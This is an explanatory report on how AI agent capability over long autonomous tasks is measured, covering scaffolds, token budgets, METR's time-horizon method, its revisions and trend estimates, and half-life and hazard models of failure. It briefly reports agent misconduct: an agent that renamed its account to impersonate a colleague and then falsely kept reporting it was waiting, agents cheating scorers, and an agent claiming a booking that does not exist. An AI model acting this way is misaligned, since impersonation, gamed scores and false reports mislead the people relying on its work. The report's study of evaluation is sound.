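# Measuring AI agent capability over multi-hour autonomous tasks

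## What is being measured when an agent works for hours

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to write and repair software, gather information and look for weaknesses in computer systems, and a single instruction can start hours of work. How well agents do this work matters to anyone deciding whether to give them a job, and to people who worry that an unsupervised agent could, for example, speed up AI research or break into a network. Much of the published measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. AI companies also test their own agents.

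An older kind of test asks a model a question and marks the answer. Testing an agent is messier because the agent changes things as it works. It edits files, installs programs, and builds on its own earlier steps, whether or not they were right. The final pass or fail reflects both the model and the extensive setup around it.

### One run, from instruction to score

A small company's invoicing program prints some totals one cent too high. An evaluator copies the program onto an isolated computer and writes instructions to find the cause, fix it, and leave everything else working. A skilled programmer who had never seen the program would need about two hours.

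A language model cannot do this alone because it only reads and produces text. It needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, feeds back results and manages its memory (many papers say "harness"). A tool is an operation that the model can request, such as running a command or editing a file. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from the instruction, a description of the tools and a few facts about the computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model either requests a tool or writes a final reply. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final reply.

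In the invoice case, the model first searches the program's files for the word "round". It reads two of the matching files and finds that the program rounds the tax on every line before adding the lines. It moves the rounding to the end and runs the program's tests. The one-cent error is gone, but a test of discounts now fails because the discount code relied on the rounded lines. The model repairs the discount code, but then refunds break because they refer to old invoices, whose totals follow the old rule. The model revises its first repair so that old invoices keep the old rule. All the tests pass, and it replies that it has fixed the error.

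That ends the run, which is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The evaluator's scorer then runs the repaired program against tests the agent never saw and records a pass or a fail. The agent's last message doesn't affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

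Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or part of a word, and two limits apply to them. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. The token budget is the most tokens an agent may use in one run before the evaluator's software stops it. Suppose the invoice prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and each cycle adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return the rest. By the sixtieth call the prompt has reached 123,000 tokens, which still fits in a 200,000-token window. But the scaffold resends the whole prompt with every call, so over *n* calls the model reads 5,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1) tokens, or 3.84 million for sixty calls. Twice as many calls would take almost four times as many tokens. Bolin points out the same quadratic growth in the data that Codex sends, though reusing earlier computation keeps the growth in the model's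 computation closer to linear. If the prompt nears the window's limit, the scaffold can replace the earlier history with a summary, which is called compaction.

A budget of "two million tokens" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator says how tokens are counted. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for UK AISI's evaluation software, describes a limit that counts all tokens by default but can instead count only those the model writes, or a weighted mix. A two-million cap on all tokens would stop the invoice run after its 43rd call, with the repair unfinished, but the same cap on the model's output alone would not stop it, because the model writes only 30,000 tokens in the whole run.

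The size of the context window is a property of the model, not the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, criticises the field for conflating three things: a task that needs many steps, a model that can take in a lot of text, and a system that keeps information from one step or session to the next. Any of these can occur without the others. An agent with a small window can complete a many-step task if its scaffold summarises well, and an agent with a huge window may still start every session with no information from the last one.

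### Four meanings of a "long" task

People who call an agent's task "long" may mean that it would take a person a long time, that the agent ran for a long time, that the agent used many tokens, or that it took many actions. A task can be long by one of these measures and not by another. The figures below are invented, and the token counts are calculated as in the invoice example.

| Run | Human working time | Agent's running time | Actions | Tokens |
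|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the invoice program | 2 hours | 15 minutes | 60 | 3.9 million |
| Renaming a database field, no mishaps | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 | 0.5 million |
| Renaming the same field, with repeated failures | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 80 | 6.8 million |
| Training a small model and reporting its accuracy | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 12 | 0.2 million |

The case in the first row misleads readers most often. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace at a given success rate, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limits. Because it is stated in human working time, readers regularly mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. An agent can finish a two-hour task before a person has read the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically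 several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code quickly and partly because they need fewer steps and look fewer things up.

Failure, by contrast, can make a run longer without making the task any harder. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, and observe that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. In the table, that fourfold increase in actions uses almost fourteen times as many tokens. Their running example is a real transcript in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions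 and 22 minutes and achieved nothing, but measured by tokens or actions it looks like more work than many successful runs.

Running time is also hard to interpret because it includes waiting, only some of which is part of the task. Most of the three hours in the last row are spent waiting for a computer. UK AISI's software sets separate limits on clock time and working time, and working time excludes delays such as queueing for the model or waiting for a person's approval. Counting actions is no clearer, because an agent that changes forty files with one script takes one action, while an agent that edits each file separately takes forty.

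Human working time is the only one of the four measures that describes the task itself. The others describe a particular agent's attempt at it, so they change with every new model or scaffold. This is a good reason to compare tasks by human time, provided someone has measured it on suitable people.

### Why a thousand short problems are not a long task

Adding up human hours can still mislead an evaluator. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems take a thousand hours of labour, but METR would count them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of the model could each take one problem. METR treats a search for particular facts in ten million words of text the same way. A long task, in METR's sense, must be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Its standard example is debugging a complex system, where each fix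 exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The invoice task meets this criterion because a second programmer who was given the broken refunds, but didn't know about the change to the rounding, would probably look in the wrong place. The thousand-problem set does not meet it, since a mistake in problem 12 does not change problem 13.

Wang and colleagues give a similar definition without mentioning hours. They call a task long when its outcome materially depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. They cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business where runs exceed 20 million tokens. The individual decisions are simple, but the run counts as long because this week's stock depends on last week's orders.

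The word "trivially" leaves room for argument. An agent updating three hundred files to a new version of a library may find that forty of them share a function and have to change together, even though the task looked like three hundred small jobs. There is no formula for how much dependence is enough, so evaluators have to use judgement.

### The parts of an evaluation

The invoice example contains a task, an environment, instructions, tools, a budget and a scorer, and a serious evaluator would also repeat the runs. These parts can be packaged simply. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that agents do by typing commands, each task is a folder with an instruction, an environment and a test script, according to the research group Epoch AI. Changing any part of the setup can change the same model's score.

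A defective task can make every agent fail. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks, some of which had wrong specifications or mismatched computing resources, and several that no agent had solved became solvable. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over many runs, the cause is usually a broken task, not an incapable agent. Incomplete instructions are a less obvious defect. If the instruction calls for a script without saying where to save it, and the scorer checks only one folder, the agent may write a perfect script and still fail.

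An agent's score depends partly on the computing resources available to it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model, run with one scaffold on the same Terminal-Bench tasks under six resource allocations. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than with the strictest cap. Up to about three times the recommended allocation, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, many of them in runs that were heading for failure anyway. Beyond that point, they made the test easier by letting agents succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages.

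Strictly speaking, a score measures a model and its scaffold together. The scaffold gives the model its tools and, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it, controls what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. Papers disagree about how much the scaffold affects success. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of software repairs in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three models and three scaffolds on 642 tasks, attributes only 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold, although one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, likewise found small differences in pass rate but differences of up to fortyfold in tokens per solved task. Token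 budgets may explain part of the disagreement, since a wasteful scaffold lowers the pass rate only slightly when tokens are plentiful but substantially when they are scarce. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also reports that models rank in much the same order across scaffolds on some benchmarks and in quite different orders on others.

UK AISI notes that its software still scores a run that hits a budget limit, nearly always as incorrect. An agent that runs out of budget one repair away from finishing therefore usually gets the same score as one that had no chance of finishing.

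The scorer can fail good work or pass bad work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Evaluators call it cheating when an agent gets a passing score by a route the task's designers did not intend or allow, but the loophole case suggests that cheating is not always easy to distinguish from a legitimate solution.

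Finally, the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because a model's output varies. METR launches six runs per task for this reason. How an evaluator scores the repeated runs matters as much as how many there are. An agent that succeeds three times in four will succeed at least once in three runs about 98% of the time, but in all three only about 42% of the time. The first figure is useful for a user who can check the results and keep a good one, and the second for a user who has to rely on every result.

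Evaluators have combined these parts in different ways. Benchmarks timed against human experts put people and agents on one scale, so evaluators can measure how success changes as tasks get longer. Other experiments vary the token budget, replace pass-or-fail tasks with open-ended research scored on a scale, or alter an agent's memory and its means of using a computer. Researchers have also re-examined apparent successes to look for cheating and to compare scoring methods. Cybersecurity evaluations use timed challenges and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a multi-step attack, and these need controls that a coding test does not. The remaining evidence comes from records of the work that agents do inside companies.

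## Benchmarks timed against human experts

A score of 60% on an ordinary benchmark means little, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Once the best models approach 100%, the score stops being useful, and the next benchmark starts a new scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed human working time as a common unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and finds the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the agent has to be more reliable.

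### Choosing the tasks

The first version of the test had 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues took 97 of them from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a METR collection covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven, each eight hours long, came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The team wrote the remaining 66 themselves. Each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. These short tasks were necessary because GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task and would otherwise have had no measurable horizon.

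The tasks in between include finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a script to do it (56 minutes), and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor (eight hours).

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. An agent can complete the whole task by typing commands. Benchmarks often include only questions that current models get wrong, which makes those models look worse against people than they are. HCAST instead aims for realistic tasks that someone with a few years' experience could do. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that models do not train on them.

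Some tasks are very similar, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. An agent that can do one can probably do the other, so METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine crossword tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### Timing the people

METR hired contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens and voices recorded so that METR could check for cheating, and they earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks in a separate web program, because the normal set-up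 adds several seconds to every measurement. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

Suppose four contractors try to repair the invoicing program from the previous section. Three succeed, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up after five. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and because it predicts agents' success better.

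The calculation leaves out the fourth contractor's five hours because it counts only successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues defend this by arguing that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to an agent, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong expertise. The pay also encouraged people to give up early and move to a task where they expected to earn more. But only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below half. Counting only successes favours quicker people, so the recorded times are probably too short and the agents' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

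Because the contractors failed some tasks, their own 50% horizon would be only about 1.5 hours if METR scored them as it scores agents, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, for the reasons just given. Still, an agent with a two-hour horizon is not equivalent to an expert with two hours to spend, because the experts did not reliably finish the tasks either.

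The contractors had never seen the code, so they lacked context. Someone who maintains a program remembers its past bugs, knows where everything is and can judge whether the company wants a quick patch or a proper fix. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a handful of real jobs from METR's own software. Three of the jobs took maintainers five minutes each and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Across the jobs that both groups tried, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the three models tested, the best of which was OpenAI's o1, never succeeded at it in about thirty runs.

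The agents' results on these jobs fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. If the ratio from this very small experiment held generally, an agent that completed a task at the edge of a two-hour horizon would save the person who normally does the job between 7 and 24 minutes.

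For short tasks, even the contractors' times are hard to interpret. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI.

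### From agent runs to a horizon

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set (Kwa and colleagues used eight runs), with limits on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for cheating and correct the scores where necessary. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

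Each run must count as a pass or a fail. For HCAST tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark is the target the human contractors were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, everyone worked for a fixed eight hours, so the pass mark is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

METR can now plot every task as a point, with human time along the bottom and the agent's success rate up the side. The bottom axis is logarithmic, so each doubling of human time takes up the same distance. The success rate usually falls from left to right, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve through the points:

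logit(*p*) = *b*(log₂ *T*₅₀ − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). When *t* equals *T*₅₀, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and *p* is 50%. Fitting finds the values of *T*₅₀ and *b* that best match the passes and fails.

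Kwa and colleagues adapted this curve from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Test designers usually estimate each question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR instead fixes a task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so a model's horizon is measured in minutes or hours and does not depend on how other models did.

OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a good worked example. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's first measurements of it, which were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers determine the curve:

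- At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 = 1.386.
- The distance between the horizons is log₂ 137 − log₂ 25 = 2.454 doublings.
- So *b* = 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.57.

GPT-5 has about a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task, which is 1.19 doublings below its 50% horizon (a logit of 0.67). Its chance falls to about 26% on an eight-hour task, which is 1.81 doublings above the horizon (a logit of −1.02).

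GPT-5's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, rather than collapsing at its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%, so the model should fail a third of one-hour tasks and still complete a quarter of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by a factor of 5.5, which is within the typical range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found.

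If the same curve held up to 99% reliability, GPT-5's horizon at that level would be about 29 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Broken tasks would also distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scorer, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%.

### What "50%" means

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could pass half of them every time and fail the other half, or it could have an even chance of passing each one. METR found a mix of the two when it looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on every run, failed another third on every run, and had varying results on the rest.

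Repeated runs help less when an agent's failures are concentrated in the same tasks. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks and six successes on fewer than 2%. GPT-5 succeeded all six times on about a third of tasks and at least once on about two thirds. It failed every run on the remaining third.

The time a task takes a person only roughly predicts whether an agent will succeed at it. An agent can succeed at one task and fail at another that takes a person equally long, so a user cannot infer from its time horizon whether it will complete a particular two-hour task.

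### Clean tasks and messy jobs

A program must be able to score every task in the suite, which rules out much ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues list other differences from ordinary work. The agent never has to negotiate or coordinate with anyone, few tasks punish a single mistake or require rationing a scarce resource, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it.

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. They estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

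However, agents improved on the messier tasks as quickly as on the cleaner ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is reasonable evidence that the trend isn't just a product of unusually tidy tasks. But the messier tasks are messy only by the standards of this suite. None of them had twelve of the features, so the comparison can't show how agents do on such work.

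The results also depend on the subject matter. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. UK AISI estimates a separate horizon for cybersecurity tasks. An eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean an agent can do a day of somebody's job. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check, and an experienced employee gets far more done in a day than METR's contractors could.

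The design works best for comparing models on well-specified work that a program can score. If the suite contains eight-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high, but the ranking and the rate of growth may still be about right. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one model's horizon.

### From a seven-month doubling to a four-month one

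In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues traced horizons back to GPT-2, which was released in 2019 and had a horizon of two seconds. A later version of the paper extends the series to OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes. Over that period, the best models' horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. To get the interval, the researchers resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculated the trend each time. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

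They also extended the line to a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. The long-run trend reaches it in about mid-2029. But o3 was already above that trend, and growth at the faster 2024 and 2025 pace would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

METR revised the whole suite in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes 73 added HCAST tasks, 15 removed tasks and 53 changed ones, for a total of 228. METR generally changed or dropped tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scorers had errors, or agents could easily cheat on them. It also moved its tests to Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. It then measured 14 models again. The horizons of five of them, in minutes with 95% intervals, changed as follows.

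| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Each new estimate lies inside the old interval, but GPT-5's estimated horizon still rose by 55% with no change to the model. If the slope of its curve stayed the same, its predicted success on a one-hour task would rise from 66% to 74%. Most of the difference came from the new tasks and from chance, but the change in software also had some effect. On the old tasks, the move to Inspect lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes.

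Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, which makes progress look faster. The last column below shows annual growth, calculated from the doubling time.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original paper | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 2019–2025, Time Horizon 1.1 | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, first suite | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
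| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, first suite | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The second row still uses results from the first suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not measure again. The starting year affects the doubling time most, and each later start gives a shorter one. The choice of tasks also affects it, and METR acknowledges that it had no strict rule for which tasks to include. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

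The intervals narrowed at the top because the new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than in the old suite, and the other 26 times are estimates. For the first suite, METR based such estimates on information like how long similar tasks and its staff's own quality-checking attempts took. The interval around a horizon does not account for errors in these estimates, because redrawing tasks at random leaves each task's human time unchanged.

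### Running out of long tasks

An evaluator can find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to 50% only if the agent fails often enough on longer tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough when the best horizon was two hours.

By February 2026 the task suite had too few difficult long tasks to measure Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. It never solved the other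 five, so the estimate depended heavily on a few tasks with uncertain human times.

In March, METR also fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values, and revised its published measurements. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. For example, the suite could not reliably distinguish an agent with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon.

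METR needed longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. If three people each spend two working weeks on one task, METR must pay for 240 hours, even if all three succeed. Ten such tasks would take about as many hours as all the human attempts used in the original paper.

METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite, TH2, contains more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Citing the news site The Information,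 it adds that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth per year. It falls between the two Time Horizon 1.1 figures for recent models, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The update therefore supports the faster recent trend without clearly showing a further acceleration. The length of the horizon was more surprising than its growth rate. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best models had reached about 40 hours, a working week, by November. If the trend continued, the horizon would double twice more to reach a working month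 in a little over seven months. That would be mid-2027, about two years before the central date in the original paper.

Errors in the estimated human times can distort both the time horizons and their trend. If METR's estimates were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that differs between short and long tasks is more serious because it also changes the doubling time.

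Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, using the time estimates that came with it. They then had contractors do four of the repairs labelled as taking under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two repairs labelled as taking one to four hours took between two and three hours. Because the estimates were too short mainly for the easy repairs, they made the horizons of older, weaker models too low and progress since then look faster. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. In TH2, the least certain times are those for the longest tasks, which most affect the horizons of the newest models. If METR has overestimated those times more than the short ones, the true doubling time is longer than 3.6 months, and if it has underestimated them, the doubling time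 is shorter.

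## How success changes as tasks get longer

A time horizon summarizes an agent's record in one number, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ in how quickly their success rates fall as tasks get longer. That difference matters to anyone who needs a success rate above 50%. The shape of the decline might also show why agents fail. Uncorrected random errors should produce one kind of curve, and a task suite in which longer tasks are also harder might produce another.

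### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) gives the simplest explanation. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a person would need. In statistical terms, he assumes a constant hazard, where the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far.

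Let *q* be the chance that the agent gets through one human minute without a fatal mistake. It then gets through *t* minutes with probability *q*ᵗ. At the 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, this probability is one half, so *q* = 2^(−1/*T*₅₀), and the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. For GPT-5, whose first measured horizon was 137 minutes, *q* is about 99.5%.

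In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by carrying on for another day. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under the same model, if horizons double every seven months, an agent would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about a year after reaching it at 50%, and at 99% about four years after.

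Ord suggests that success falls on longer tasks because they are chains of subtasks, and failing any one subtask fails the whole task. If that is right, agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

### A decline that is too gradual

For GPT-5, the half-life model predicts 74% success on one-hour tasks and 9% on eight-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve gives 66% and 26%, so the half-life model overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. It also predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, while METR reported 25. The mismatch grows with newer models in the table, which gives all horizons in minutes.

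| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 15 | 19 |
| o3 | 92 | 20 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 25 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 | 63 | 280 |

The first row uses the figures in Ord's paper, and the next two use those that tdo relayed. The last row uses METR's original February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, from before it corrected its curve-fitting. Cotra reports that the corrected 50% horizon was about 12 hours. A 12-hour half-life implies an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, almost four times the original 63 minutes. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, and finds it hard to rule out 50%. Even a 50% increase would raise the original 63 minutes to only about 95 minutes.

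Part of the mismatch may come from the curve METR fits. A two-parameter logistic cannot fit high and low success rates separately. METR points out that an agent that gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Opus 4.6 solved most of the suite's longest software tasks at least some of the time, which would flatten its curve and could lower its 80% horizon. A fairer test compares each formula with the individual passes and fails.

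Hamilton (2026) ran such a test with the Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

Here *λ* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the hazard changes during the task. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human contractors. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

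The value of *k* matters most far from the horizon. On a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, success would be 0.4% with a constant hazard, 9% with a *k* of 0.6, and 22% with the human value of 0.37. With the same horizon, a lower *k* also means more failures on short tasks.

In Hamilton's data, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven of the 14 AI models and METR's logistic for the other seven. A Weibull curve drawn through GPT-5's two horizons has a *k* of about 0.67 and predicts 67% success at one hour and 20% at eight, fairly close to the logistic. But its 99% horizon is 14 seconds, about half the logistic figure. Ord cites a much larger gap from Hamilton's fits, with a Weibull 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic one. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to settle which curve is right at very high reliability, so a 99% horizon that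 comes from extending either one is too uncertain to plan around.

### Easy and hard tasks in one suite

METR's data contain only the final result of each run, and each task has only one length. The curve therefore compares different tasks, so a falling hazard doesn't directly show that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton does interpret it that way, as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work.

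Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of a suite's tasks and thirty minutes on the other half, and the hazard stays constant during each task. The agent will succeed on 59% of one-hour tasks, 47% of two-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. A single half-life that gave 59% at one hour would give 35% at two hours and 1.5% at eight. The overall hazard seems to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half of the suite.

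Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon. Even a hazard that rises during every task can produce the same curve. The human value of 0.37 has a similar problem because it pools contractors of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty.

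Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran an agent several times on one task, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. Independent runs with the success rates on METR's curve would agree only about 60% of the time. The higher agreement suggests that differences between tasks account for much of the gradual decline in success as tasks get longer. If so, success on tasks of fixed difficulty must fall more steeply with length than the overall curve does.

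Zhao used this agreement to re-estimate *k*, and none of the main analyses showed a falling hazard. For all five leading models in METR's first suite, the results suggested a rising hazard. The evidence from the revised suite is weaker. Three of the five models with runs in separate batches showed a rising hazard, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

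These results describe what happens during a run only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and METR's data cannot confirm it.

### The same steps inside a longer task

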